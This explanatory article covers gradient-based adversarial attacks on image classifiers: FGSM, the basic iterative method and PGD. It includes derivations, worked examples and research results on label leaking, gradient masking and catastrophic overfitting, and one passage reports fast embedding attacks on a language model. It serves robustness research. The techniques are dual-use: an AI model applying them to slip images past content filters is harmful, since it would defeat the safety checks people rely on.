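# Non-targeted gradient attacks on image classifiers and the effect of the number of steps

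## What a non-targeted attack on an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A non-targeted adversarial attack changes the picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns any wrong label. Researchers use such attacks mainly to measure a classifier's robustness, usually reported as the share of pictures it still labels correctly under attack. Most of these attacks find the change by following a gradient in one or more steps, and the measured robustness can depend heavily on the number of steps.

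### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to 150,528 numbers. Call the whole list x. The network passes x through layers of arithmetic, whose constants, the weights, come from training, and ends with one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. A logit can have any size and either sign, so a final function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

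p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, husky, malamute and airliner, gives a photograph of a husky the logits 4, 3 and 0. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the classifier labels the photograph a husky. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, here 4 − 3 = 1, and a negative margin means the classifier has mislabeled the image.

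Cross-entropy loss condenses the result into one number, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class y:

J(x, y) = −log p_y

For the husky, the loss is 0.33. Suppose a small change to the photograph shifts the logits to 3, 3.5 and 0. The probability of husky falls to 0.37, the loss rises to 0.99, the margin is −0.5, and the classifier now predicts malamute.

### The gradient with respect to the image

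During training, the images stay fixed, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights show how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. An attacker uses the same loss but keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels. Both gradients can be computed by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) omits the weights from the notation J(x, y) because they are constant during an attack.

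The gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, has one entry for every pixel value. An entry of 0.002 means that raising that value by one level raises the loss by about 0.002; for an entry of −0.002, lowering the value has that effect. For a small change δ to the whole picture the effects add up:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The attack is possible because the effects of many small changes add up. If the gradient's entries averaged only 0.00001 in absolute size, moving all 150,528 values by one level, each in the direction that raises the loss, would add about 1.5 to the loss, which would be more than enough to make the classifier label the husky as something else.

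However, the approximation holds only close to x, because the network is nonlinear and its derivatives change as the pixels change. A one-step attack uses the derivatives at the original image for the whole distance, while a many-step attack recomputes them along the way, which requires one more backpropagation for each additional step.

### Any wrong label

In a non-targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to make any incorrect prediction, whereas in a targeted attack the attacker wants it to predict one particular incorrect class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) define the terms this way in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, their report on a contest at the NIPS 2017 conference. Most of the literature does the same, often using "untargeted" for "non-targeted". Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, prefer "error-generic" and "error-specific".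 They reserve "targeted" for attacks on a particular user or set of samples, so the word may have a different meaning in the security literature.

A non-targeted attack changes the image x to increase the loss J(x, y) for the true class y, while a targeted attack changes it to decrease the loss J(x, t) for a chosen class t.

The non-targeted goal is easier than the targeted one because every targeted success is also a non-targeted success. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that much of this research uses, a non-targeted attacker has 999 acceptable outcomes and a targeted attacker has one. If each class is pictured as a region in the space of all possible pictures, a targeted attack must reach a particular region, which may be far away, while a non-targeted attack only has to leave the region it starts in. Biggio and Roli write the non-targeted objective as the highest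 score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Increasing this quantity moves the picture toward the closest competing class.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the untargeted attack "strictly easier" in theory, but notes cases where targeting every wrong class in turn works better than one untargeted run. Many untargeted attacks reduce the classifier's confidence in the true class, while targeted attacks increase its confidence in another class, and these are not exact inverses. Any error that a targeted run finds also counts as a non-targeted success, so when the untargeted run does worse, the weakness is in its search method and not in its goal.

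ImageNet has many similar classes, and the class most easily confused with one breed of sled dog tends to be another breed of sled dog. Kurakin and colleagues noted in their 2016 paper that non-targeted attacks on ImageNet can produce "uninteresting misclassifications" for this reason. They therefore added a targeted attack that pushes the image toward the class the network ranks as least likely, which might make the network label a dog as an airplane.

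In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They computed perturbations on one network at a time and collected 289,244 cases in which another network misclassified the perturbed photograph. In 71% of these cases, the wrong label was already among that other network's top five classes for the clean photograph. Of the cases that started from a canine, 84.6% ended as another canine. ImageNet has 130 canine classes by their count, so the share would have been about 13% if wrong labels had been spread evenly over all classes. For birds, the observed share was 71%, compared with roughly 6% under an even spread. These percentages may not carry over to a direct non-targeted attack, because the attacks steered the first network toward a chosen class and the errors were measured on a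 second network. The pattern is still strong enough to matter. Ozbulak and colleagues question the practice of counting a confusion of two brown dogs and a misread road sign equally in a success rate.

### Two problems, and how to measure a change

Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the attacked picture and the original, and ‖δ‖ for its size. Attacks set out to solve one of two problems:

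- **Fixed budget:** find the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that makes J(x + δ, y) as large as possible.
- **Minimum norm:** find the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the label of x + δ is not y.

In both, every pixel value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 255 so that the result is a valid image. Averaging over a test set gives two definitions of robustness, one being the mean worst-case loss at a given ε and the other the mean or median distance to the nearest error.

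Carlini and colleagues stress that an exact solution is usually infeasible to compute for networks of practical size, so an attack returns some δ that may not be the best one. The loss it reaches is at most the true maximum, and the perturbation it finds is at least as large as the true minimum, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

Another gap in the fixed-budget problem is that the loss is only a proxy for misclassification. If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and the first class is the true one, the loss is 1.08 and the label is correct. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the label is wrong even though the loss is lower, at 0.80.

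The choice between the minimum-norm and fixed-budget problems depends on the purpose. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial perturbations should be as small as possible. They argue that minimal perturbations show how sensitive a model is, but that a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the model confidently wrong, so a security test should do the same. The minimum-norm problem does have a practical advantage, because sorting the distances found for each image gives accuracy at every budget, while a plain fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε.

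The size of a perturbation is usually measured by its L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or its L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. Suppose four pixel values of 100, 150, 200 and 50 become 102, 148, 201 and 50. The changes are 2, −2, 1 and 0, so the L∞ norm is 2 and the L2 norm is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. If only the third value changed, from 200 to 203, both norms would be 3. Both perturbations have the same L2 norm, but only the first, which spreads the change over several values, fits an L∞ budget of 2. An L∞ budget of ε lets every value change by up to ε, however many values there are, while the L2 norm grows as more values change. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224×224 RGB image by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 3,100.

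Budgets can be confusing because pixel scales differ. Many programs divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 levels then becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, so "ε = 8" and "ε = 8/255" normally mean the same thing. Some networks use other scales. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) illustrate their attack with ε = 0.007. That would be nearly two levels on a 0-to-1 scale, but they equate it with the smallest step of an 8-bit image because the network they attacked converts pixel values to its own scale. In the same paper, they attack handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, about 64 levels out of 255.

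Even with a budget that large, people can still read the digits, which are nearly pure black and white. A budget makes sense only if it leaves an image's true class unchanged, and the largest such budget depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues observe that an L∞ change of 0.2 makes most pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, unrecognisable. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture plain grey.

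### Access, transfer and scores

To compute ∇ₓJ directly, the attacker needs access to the model's architecture and weights, called white-box access. Few real attackers have it. The main reason for assuming it is to test against worst-case adversaries, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST.

An attacker without access to the target model's internals can compute a perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and try it on the target. If the perturbation also fools the target, it is said to transfer. Kurakin and colleagues write in the contest report that anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100% of perturbations transfer, depending on the two models and the data.

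Two scores summarise an attack: the attack success rate and the classifier's robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly, and an attack turns 600 of those 800 into errors. The attack success rate is 600/800, or 75%. Robust accuracy, the share of all pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, is 200/1,000, or 20%. Papers differ on whether the success rate includes pictures that the model got wrong from the start, so comparing success rates between papers requires first checking which denominator each paper uses.

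Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer attacks pictures during training and trains the model to label them correctly anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested with the same kind of attack they had trained against, which Carlini and colleagues warn is likely to overestimate robustness. Adversarial training also tends to make the model somewhat less accurate on clean pictures.

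### Why people run these attacks

The obvious motive is security, since someone might want a spam image to pass a filter or a forbidden picture to look harmless to a content detector. But Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences have mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no tie to a specific security concern. The criticism is fair with regard to attackers, since someone trying to defeat a filter has little reason to keep every pixel within 8 levels of an original.

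A stronger reason to study these attacks is to measure a model's worst-case behaviour. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose behaviour in adversarial situations is worth studying even if nobody would try to make it crash. Random testing is inadequate for this purpose. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion, whereas a deliberate search may find the failure directly. They concede that small-norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under such a narrow restriction will almost certainly fail under looser ones. A model that withstands attacks within the budget is not guaranteed to withstand attacks outside it.

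### Where the attacks came from

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. In 2013, two groups independently developed gradient attacks on neural networks.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied attacks on classifiers as a computer security problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017). They used gradient descent to lower a classifier's score for "malicious", and whenever a step went beyond the permitted distance from the original, they projected the result back to the limit. In one demonstration, they made a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. They ran that attack for 500 steps, each of which changed the image's total grey level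 by 10. Against a linear detector of malicious PDF files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. Their classifiers had only two classes, so there was only one possible wrong label and no difference between targeted and non-targeted attacks.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what networks learn, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They posed the minimum-norm problem in L2 with a target label and solved it approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that evaluates the gradient many times. On handwritten digits, perturbations typically about 0.06 in size on the 0-to-1 scale reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to people but left accuracy at 51%, so the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Some of the perturbations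 also transferred to other digit models, causing error rates between 2% and 87%.

Both groups' methods were iterative, and the L-BFGS search was slow. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and takes one step.

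## Attacking with a single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the linear approximation of the loss as exact. If g is the gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y) at the original image, the attacker wants the perturbation δ that maximizes g · δ, the sum of the terms g_i δ_i, while keeping every |δ_i| within the budget ε.

### The derivation

An L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can choose each change on its own. The term g_i δ_i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as g_i and uses the whole budget, and it then equals ε|g_i|. Doing this for every value gives

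δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign(g) replaces each entry of g by +1 or −1 (or by 0 where the entry is zero). The predicted gain in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, which is the L1 norm of g:

g · δ = ε‖g‖₁

After the step, the attacker clips any pixel value outside the valid range. The attack requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

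With an L2 budget, all pixel values draw on one shared allowance, and the attacker should spend more of it where the derivative is larger. The dot product of g with a vector of fixed length is greatest when the two point the same way, which gives

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and a predicted gain of ε‖g‖₂. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, include this version among the one-step attacks they compare on ImageNet.

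An FGSM perturbation can differ a good deal from an L2 step. FGSM uses only the signs of the derivatives, so it changes even a pixel that barely affects the loss by the full ε. Suppose an image has four pixel values with derivatives 0.09, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01. With ε = 2 levels, FGSM changes them by 2, 2, −2 and 2, for a predicted increase in loss of 0.24. An L2 step with the same L2 norm, 4, changes the values by about 3.9, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4, for a predicted increase of 0.37. The L2 step increases the loss more because it concentrates on the first value, but it exceeds the L∞ budget of 2.

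### The linearity explanation

A linear score shows how much the direction of a perturbation matters. Let the score be w · x, where x holds the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour picture on the 0-to-1 scale and every weight in w is either 0.001 or −0.001. With ε = 1/255, a single pixel level, FGSM shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. If the attacker picks each sign by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel, so the shift averages zero and has a typical size of √150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.0015. FGSM's shift is √150,528, or about 388, times as large. To match it, random noise would typically have to change every pixel by about 388 levels, but no pixel can change by more than 255.

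If a linear score has n weights of average size m, FGSM shifts it by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to argue that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, since designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. Others had speculated earlier that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

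"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first reports results for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is exact for such a two-class linear model, so one step finds the worst perturbation within the budget and further steps cannot improve on it. The paper also plots a deep network's logits as a digit is moved along the FGSM direction. The curves were made of straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε.

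Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise the main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They point out that the clean score w · x also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio between the shift and the score need not change. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, about 50 times as many values, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are roughly 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions did not make the classifier easier to fool.

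They also constructed two classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to use only the right half. An attacker can change the classifier's label only by pushing that half past mid-grey, and a person would then label the image differently too.

The objection refutes the claim that linearity and high dimension are sufficient. In the example with 150,528 weights, suppose every pixel value is 0.25 away from mid-grey and the score is measured from mid-grey. If the signs of the weights match the picture, the clean score is about 38, so a shift of 0.59 has little effect. If the signs are unrelated to the picture, the clean score is typically about 0.1, and the same shift can reverse its sign. A full explanation must therefore include why a trained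 classifier relies on patterns that are faint in the data. Tanay and Griffin propose that the class boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data, along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that overfitting encourages this. None of this affects the derivation of FGSM or its advantage over random noise.

Deep networks are also less linear than the linearity explanation suggests. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces in a network's output along lines through an image and found significantly more in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper presents this as falsifying the explanation's basic assumption. The result rules out exact linearity, but a curve made of many short linear pieces can still be nearly straight.

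Error rates on ImageNet show the practical effect of the loss's curvature. If the loss were linear, FGSM would increase it 16 times as much at ε = 32 as at ε = 2. Kurakin and colleagues report an error rate that stays between about 63% and 69% over that whole range. FGSM could have fooled the network on more images, since a many-step attack in the same study succeeded on more than 99% of them. Its error rate barely changes because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss 32 levels away.

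### Label leaking

FGSM therefore understates how much damage a given budget allows on an ordinary network. The error can be much larger on a network trained on one-step attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. The trained network labelled 76.6% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was higher on FGSM images, between 86.2% and 88.7% depending on ε. The researchers called the cause label leaking. The attacker uses the true label to compute the loss, and a single sign step turns that label into a simple, predictable pattern. The network had learned to recover the label from this pattern.

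The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because the attack's output is then less predictable. It also disappeared when the one-step attack did not use the true label. For example, they trained and tested another copy of the network with a single step toward the class that the network ranks least likely. This copy scored 77.3% on clean pictures and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. They recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own prediction when measuring robustness with one step. They also re-examined the adversarially trained digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000. So few would have been easy to miss among the many errors that the attack caused.

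Even without the leak, accuracy under a single-step attack can overstate robustness. A network trained with the least-likely-class step kept about 74% accuracy under that attack at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues then attacked it with 20 steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small sign steps, using the same budget. Accuracy fell to 23.2%, slightly below the 25.9% of a network with no defence. Taking 20 steps toward the least likely class instead reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

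### A random first step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that even a one-step attack could expose the weakness of this network, provided that it did not start at the original image. Their attack first moves every pixel value by α in a random direction and then spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

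The perturbation stays within ε, and the attack still computes only one gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the ordinary step toward the least likely class gave an error rate of 26.6%. Using half the perturbation budget for the random move first raised the error rate to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random move reached only 58.3%, so on this network the gradient at the original image was a worse first move than a random direction. On an ordinary Inception v3, the random move raised the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, but two gradient steps raised it to 86.3%.

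Tramèr and colleagues explain the result by what one-step training rewards. Training lowers the loss at the point where the attack lands. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, or it can bend its loss surface close to each image so that the gradient there no longer points toward errors. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking. They found several traces of it:

- The cosine similarity between one-step and many-step perturbations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one.
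- The gradient was larger on the trained network than on the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not become flat.
- One-step perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, caused 36.3% errors on the trained network, more than the 26.6% from its own gradient.

A digit classifier trained on the randomised attack exceeded 90% accuracy against that attack, but a 20-step attack still reduced its accuracy to 18.0%.

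### Catastrophic overfitting

Developers kept using one-step training because many-step training is slower. Training on an attack of N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training, whereas FGSM training takes about twice as long. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) investigated why one-step training kept failing. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack from a random start, using 50 steps and 10 starts per image.

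| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

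Wong and colleagues' random start draws each pixel's change uniformly between −ε and ε, where Tramèr and colleagues had used only the two values −α and α. With this start, FGSM training worked at a normal step size but still failed at a step of 16/255. Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training while the model continues to resist the one-step attack.

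Pan (2026) tracked the collapse during training in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In one CIFAR-10 run with plain FGSM training, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training data. A second run saved checkpoints every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under the 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero.

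A few more steps are not enough to detect the collapse. Pan also tested the failing model with three steps of 2/255 each, and its measured accuracy rose to 86% while its accuracy under the 10-step attack collapsed. Three such steps can change a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the full budget of 8/255, so the short attack was limited by the size of its perturbation as well as by its direction. Testing this model with only FGSM and the three-step attack would have made it look robust.

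Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Pan interpolated between a running average of the weights, which was still robust, and the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. On this account, training cannot undo the drift because the drift barely changes the training loss. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger pattern, and argues that the network overfits to the attack's noise, which acts as the trigger. This explanation resembles label leaking. It and Pan's could both be true, since Pan's concerns the weights and the backdoor explanation concerns what the network responds to.

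### Stronger noise as a remedy

The random start only partly solved the problem. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that the random start fails at larger budgets. They attributed its benefit to shorter perturbations, over which the linear approximation is more accurate. After a random start, a step of ε and clipping to the budget, many pixels are still short of the limit, so the typical L2 norm is about 18% smaller than with plain FGSM.

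de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, then prevented the collapse with longer perturbations, which counts against that explanation. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image and not as part of the attack. It adds noise η, drawn uniformly between −k and k for each pixel, and takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image:

x_train = x + η + ε · sign(∇J(x + η, y))

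The default noise level k is 2ε, and the method does not clip the result to the budget around x. A pixel can therefore move by as much as 3ε, and the typical L2 norm is about 1.5 times that of FGSM. Both changes matter, because clipping would cancel much of the gradient step when the noise is large, and weak noise without clipping does not reliably prevent the collapse. After training, the loss surface around the images was smooth again, so the noise seems to keep the single gradient informative.

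On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, the model trained with FGSM had 0.08% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while the one trained with N-FGSM had 17.12%. Their clean accuracies were similar, at 48.55% and 47.70%, so clean accuracy did not reveal the difference. Training with the ordinary random start reached 16.49%, close to N-FGSM, and at ε = 2/255 plain FGSM training did not collapse. The advantage of strong noise is clearest at large budgets on smaller datasets. N-FGSM also matched GradAlign, a method by Andriushchenko and Flammarion that penalises misaligned gradients, with a third of the computation.

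De Jorge and colleagues found that training with two PGD steps also collapsed at larger budgets. Training with ten steps did not collapse, and it gave higher robust accuracy than N-FGSM, by a margin that grew with ε. However, each attack took about ten times as much computation. They had to adjust N-FGSM's default noise level in a few settings, including ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10 with a larger network.

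Many other remedies have since been proposed, and *SORA* (2026) lists random noise, regularisation and adaptive step sizes among the main approaches. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Pan under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, N-FGSM scored 47.77% and ranked eleventh among 19 earlier fast methods. Pan's method reached 50.45%, close to the 50.49% scored by many-step training with averaged weights. After every epoch, Pan's method tests the model with 10-step PGD and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped by more than 8 points. None of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but four runs are too few to exclude a substantial failure rate. Although the method is designed to save steps during training, it still needs a many-step attack to check whether the training worked.

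### What one step is still used for

Single-step attacks are still used mainly for fast adversarial training, because training needs a new perturbation for every image in every epoch and can tolerate imperfect ones. FGSM is also useful as a quick first test. If it breaks a model, the model is not robust at that budget, but its failure is very little evidence of robustness. Single-step perturbations are also useful for attacking models whose gradients are unavailable. Kurakin and colleagues found that they transferred between ImageNet networks more often than many-step ones.

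Even one backward pass is too slow for some purposes. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) avoid it by predicting the gradient from the network's hidden states, the intermediate values computed in a forward pass. They fit a linear regression from hidden states to true gradients on a set of training examples. At attack time, they run only the first part of the forward pass, predict the gradient and take the usual sign step.

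Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on language models using targeted attacks, perturbing the numerical vectors that represent the input text. On Qwen3-4B, replacing true gradients with predicted ones in a single-step attack raised the number of perturbations per second from 5.1 to 60.5. The success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but successful attacks per second still rose from 0.65 to 4.11. Taking ten steps instead of one raised the success rate to 35.6% with true gradients but lowered it to 3.9% with predicted gradients. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that prediction errors compound from step to step.

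The predictor also needs fitting again for each model and type of input. In one configuration, it took about 1,300 to 2,100 attacks to save as much time as the fitting took. Whether image classifiers would allow a similar speed-up is unknown. Even if they did, it would be more useful for mass-producing training examples than for measuring robustness, where losing half of FGSM's successes would matter more than speed.

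## Attacking with many small steps

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole distance. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in their 2016 paper on attacks in the physical world, recomputes the gradient after every small step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that researchers most often use to measure robustness, differs from BIM only in where it starts.

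### The basic iterative method

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss J(x_t, y) with respect to the pixels of the current image x_t.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
5. Clip to the budget: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it to the original plus or minus ε.
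6. Clip to valid pixels: set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255.
7. Go back to instruction 2 until T updates are complete, then return the image.

In one line, with both kinds of clipping folded into one function:

x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y)))

The budget limits the distance from the original image, not from the previous step's image, so the perturbation stays within ε however many steps the attacker takes. With one step (T = 1) of size α = ε, the procedure is FGSM.

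Each update is a small FGSM attack on the current image, with α in place of ε. Taking the sign of the gradient makes the step length independent of the gradient's size, so BIM keeps moving at the same pace where ordinary gradient ascent would slow down. Kurakin and colleagues attribute BIM's rapid progress to this constant pace in their contest report.

With two pixel values, the images within an L∞ budget form a square centred on the original. With three they form a cube, and with 150,528 they form a 150,528-dimensional cube. The valid images form a larger box, and the allowed images are the overlap of the two, which is also a box. If a pixel value is 250 and ε is 8, for example, the allowed values run from 242 to 255. Clipping moves each value separately to its nearest allowed value, so it returns the allowed image closest to the one the step produced. This operation is called a projection.

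The attack continues after the image reaches the edge of the box. A pixel value at its limit stays there as long as the sign of its gradient points outward, while the other values keep changing, so the image moves along that edge. If the sign later flips, the value moves back inside the box.

With other norms, projection needs more care. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps by α · g/‖g‖₂ and scales the whole perturbation down if it exceeds the budget. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that projecting onto this budget and then clipping to valid pixels can leave more of the budget unused than necessary. Suppose two pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale are 0.9 and 0.5, the L1 budget is 0.4, and a step has raised them by 0.5 and 0.2. Projecting onto the budget reduces the changes to 0.35 and 0.05. The first value cannot exceed 1, so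 clipping then cuts its change to 0.1, for a total of 0.15. Exact projection instead finds the closest image that satisfies both limits, which has changes of 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.3. Croce and Hein found that it strengthened almost all the L1 attacks they tried. The problem does not arise with an L∞ budget, because each value has its own limit.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and let u and v be the changes to the only two pixel values in an image. Near this image, the margin is

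m(u, v) = 0.6 − u − 0.2v + v²

The attack starts at (0, 0), where m = 0.6, and each change may be at most ε = 1 in either direction. The attacker wants to make the margin m negative. With only two classes, lowering m and raising the cross-entropy loss require changes with the same signs. The range of valid pixel values does not affect this example.

The derivative of m is −1 with respect to u and −0.2 + 2v with respect to v. Both derivatives are negative at the start, so FGSM increases both values and moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation gives a margin of 0.6 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.6 there, but the true margin is 0.4, so the attack fails.

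BIM with α = 0.25 makes the same first move but stops after a quarter of the distance:

| Step | Position (u, v) | Margin m | Derivative for v | Next move of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.6 | −0.2 | up |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.3625 | 0.3 | down |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.1 | −0.2 | up |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | −0.1375 | 0.3 | down |
| 4 | (1, 0) | −0.4 | | |

The attack crosses the boundary at the third step and ends with a margin of −0.4. The lowest margin in the square is −0.41, at (1, 0.1), so four steps get close to the worst case.

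The difference comes entirely from the curvature term v², which makes raising v helpful only up to 0.1 and harmful beyond that. FGSM uses only the derivative at the start, which does not show this change. Without the v² term, FGSM's prediction of −0.6 would be correct, and BIM would take four steps to reach the same corner.

FGSM fails on this image at every budget because it always moves along the diagonal u = v = t, where the margin is 0.6 − 1.2t + t² and never falls below 0.24. BIM already succeeds at (0.75, 0.25), which is within a budget of 0.75.

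### Random starts and restarts

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) popularised the version of BIM now called PGD. It differs from BIM only in its starting point. The attacker adds a random change, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, to each pixel value of the original image, clips the result to valid pixel values, and starts from there.

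The name "PGD" is unfortunate, as Kurakin and colleagues point out. Projected gradient descent is a general optimisation method much older than this attack, and BIM projects in the same way. Some papers use "PGD" for a run that starts at the original image, so anyone reproducing a result has to check the starting point.

A random start moves the attack away from the original image, where adversarial training can leave a misleading gradient. It also makes repeated runs useful, because PGD takes a different path from each start, while BIM is deterministic on an ordinary network and returns the same image every time. The attacker can run PGD R times per image and count the image as an error if any run succeeds, though restarts don't help on an image where every path fails. If each run succeeds on an image with probability 0.1, at least one of 20 independent runs succeeds with probability 1 −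 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Mądry and colleagues explored how the loss varies within the budget by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from a digit dataset and five from CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the box, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not find much higher losses than PGD, and they proposed robustness to PGD as a stand-in for robustness to all such attacks.

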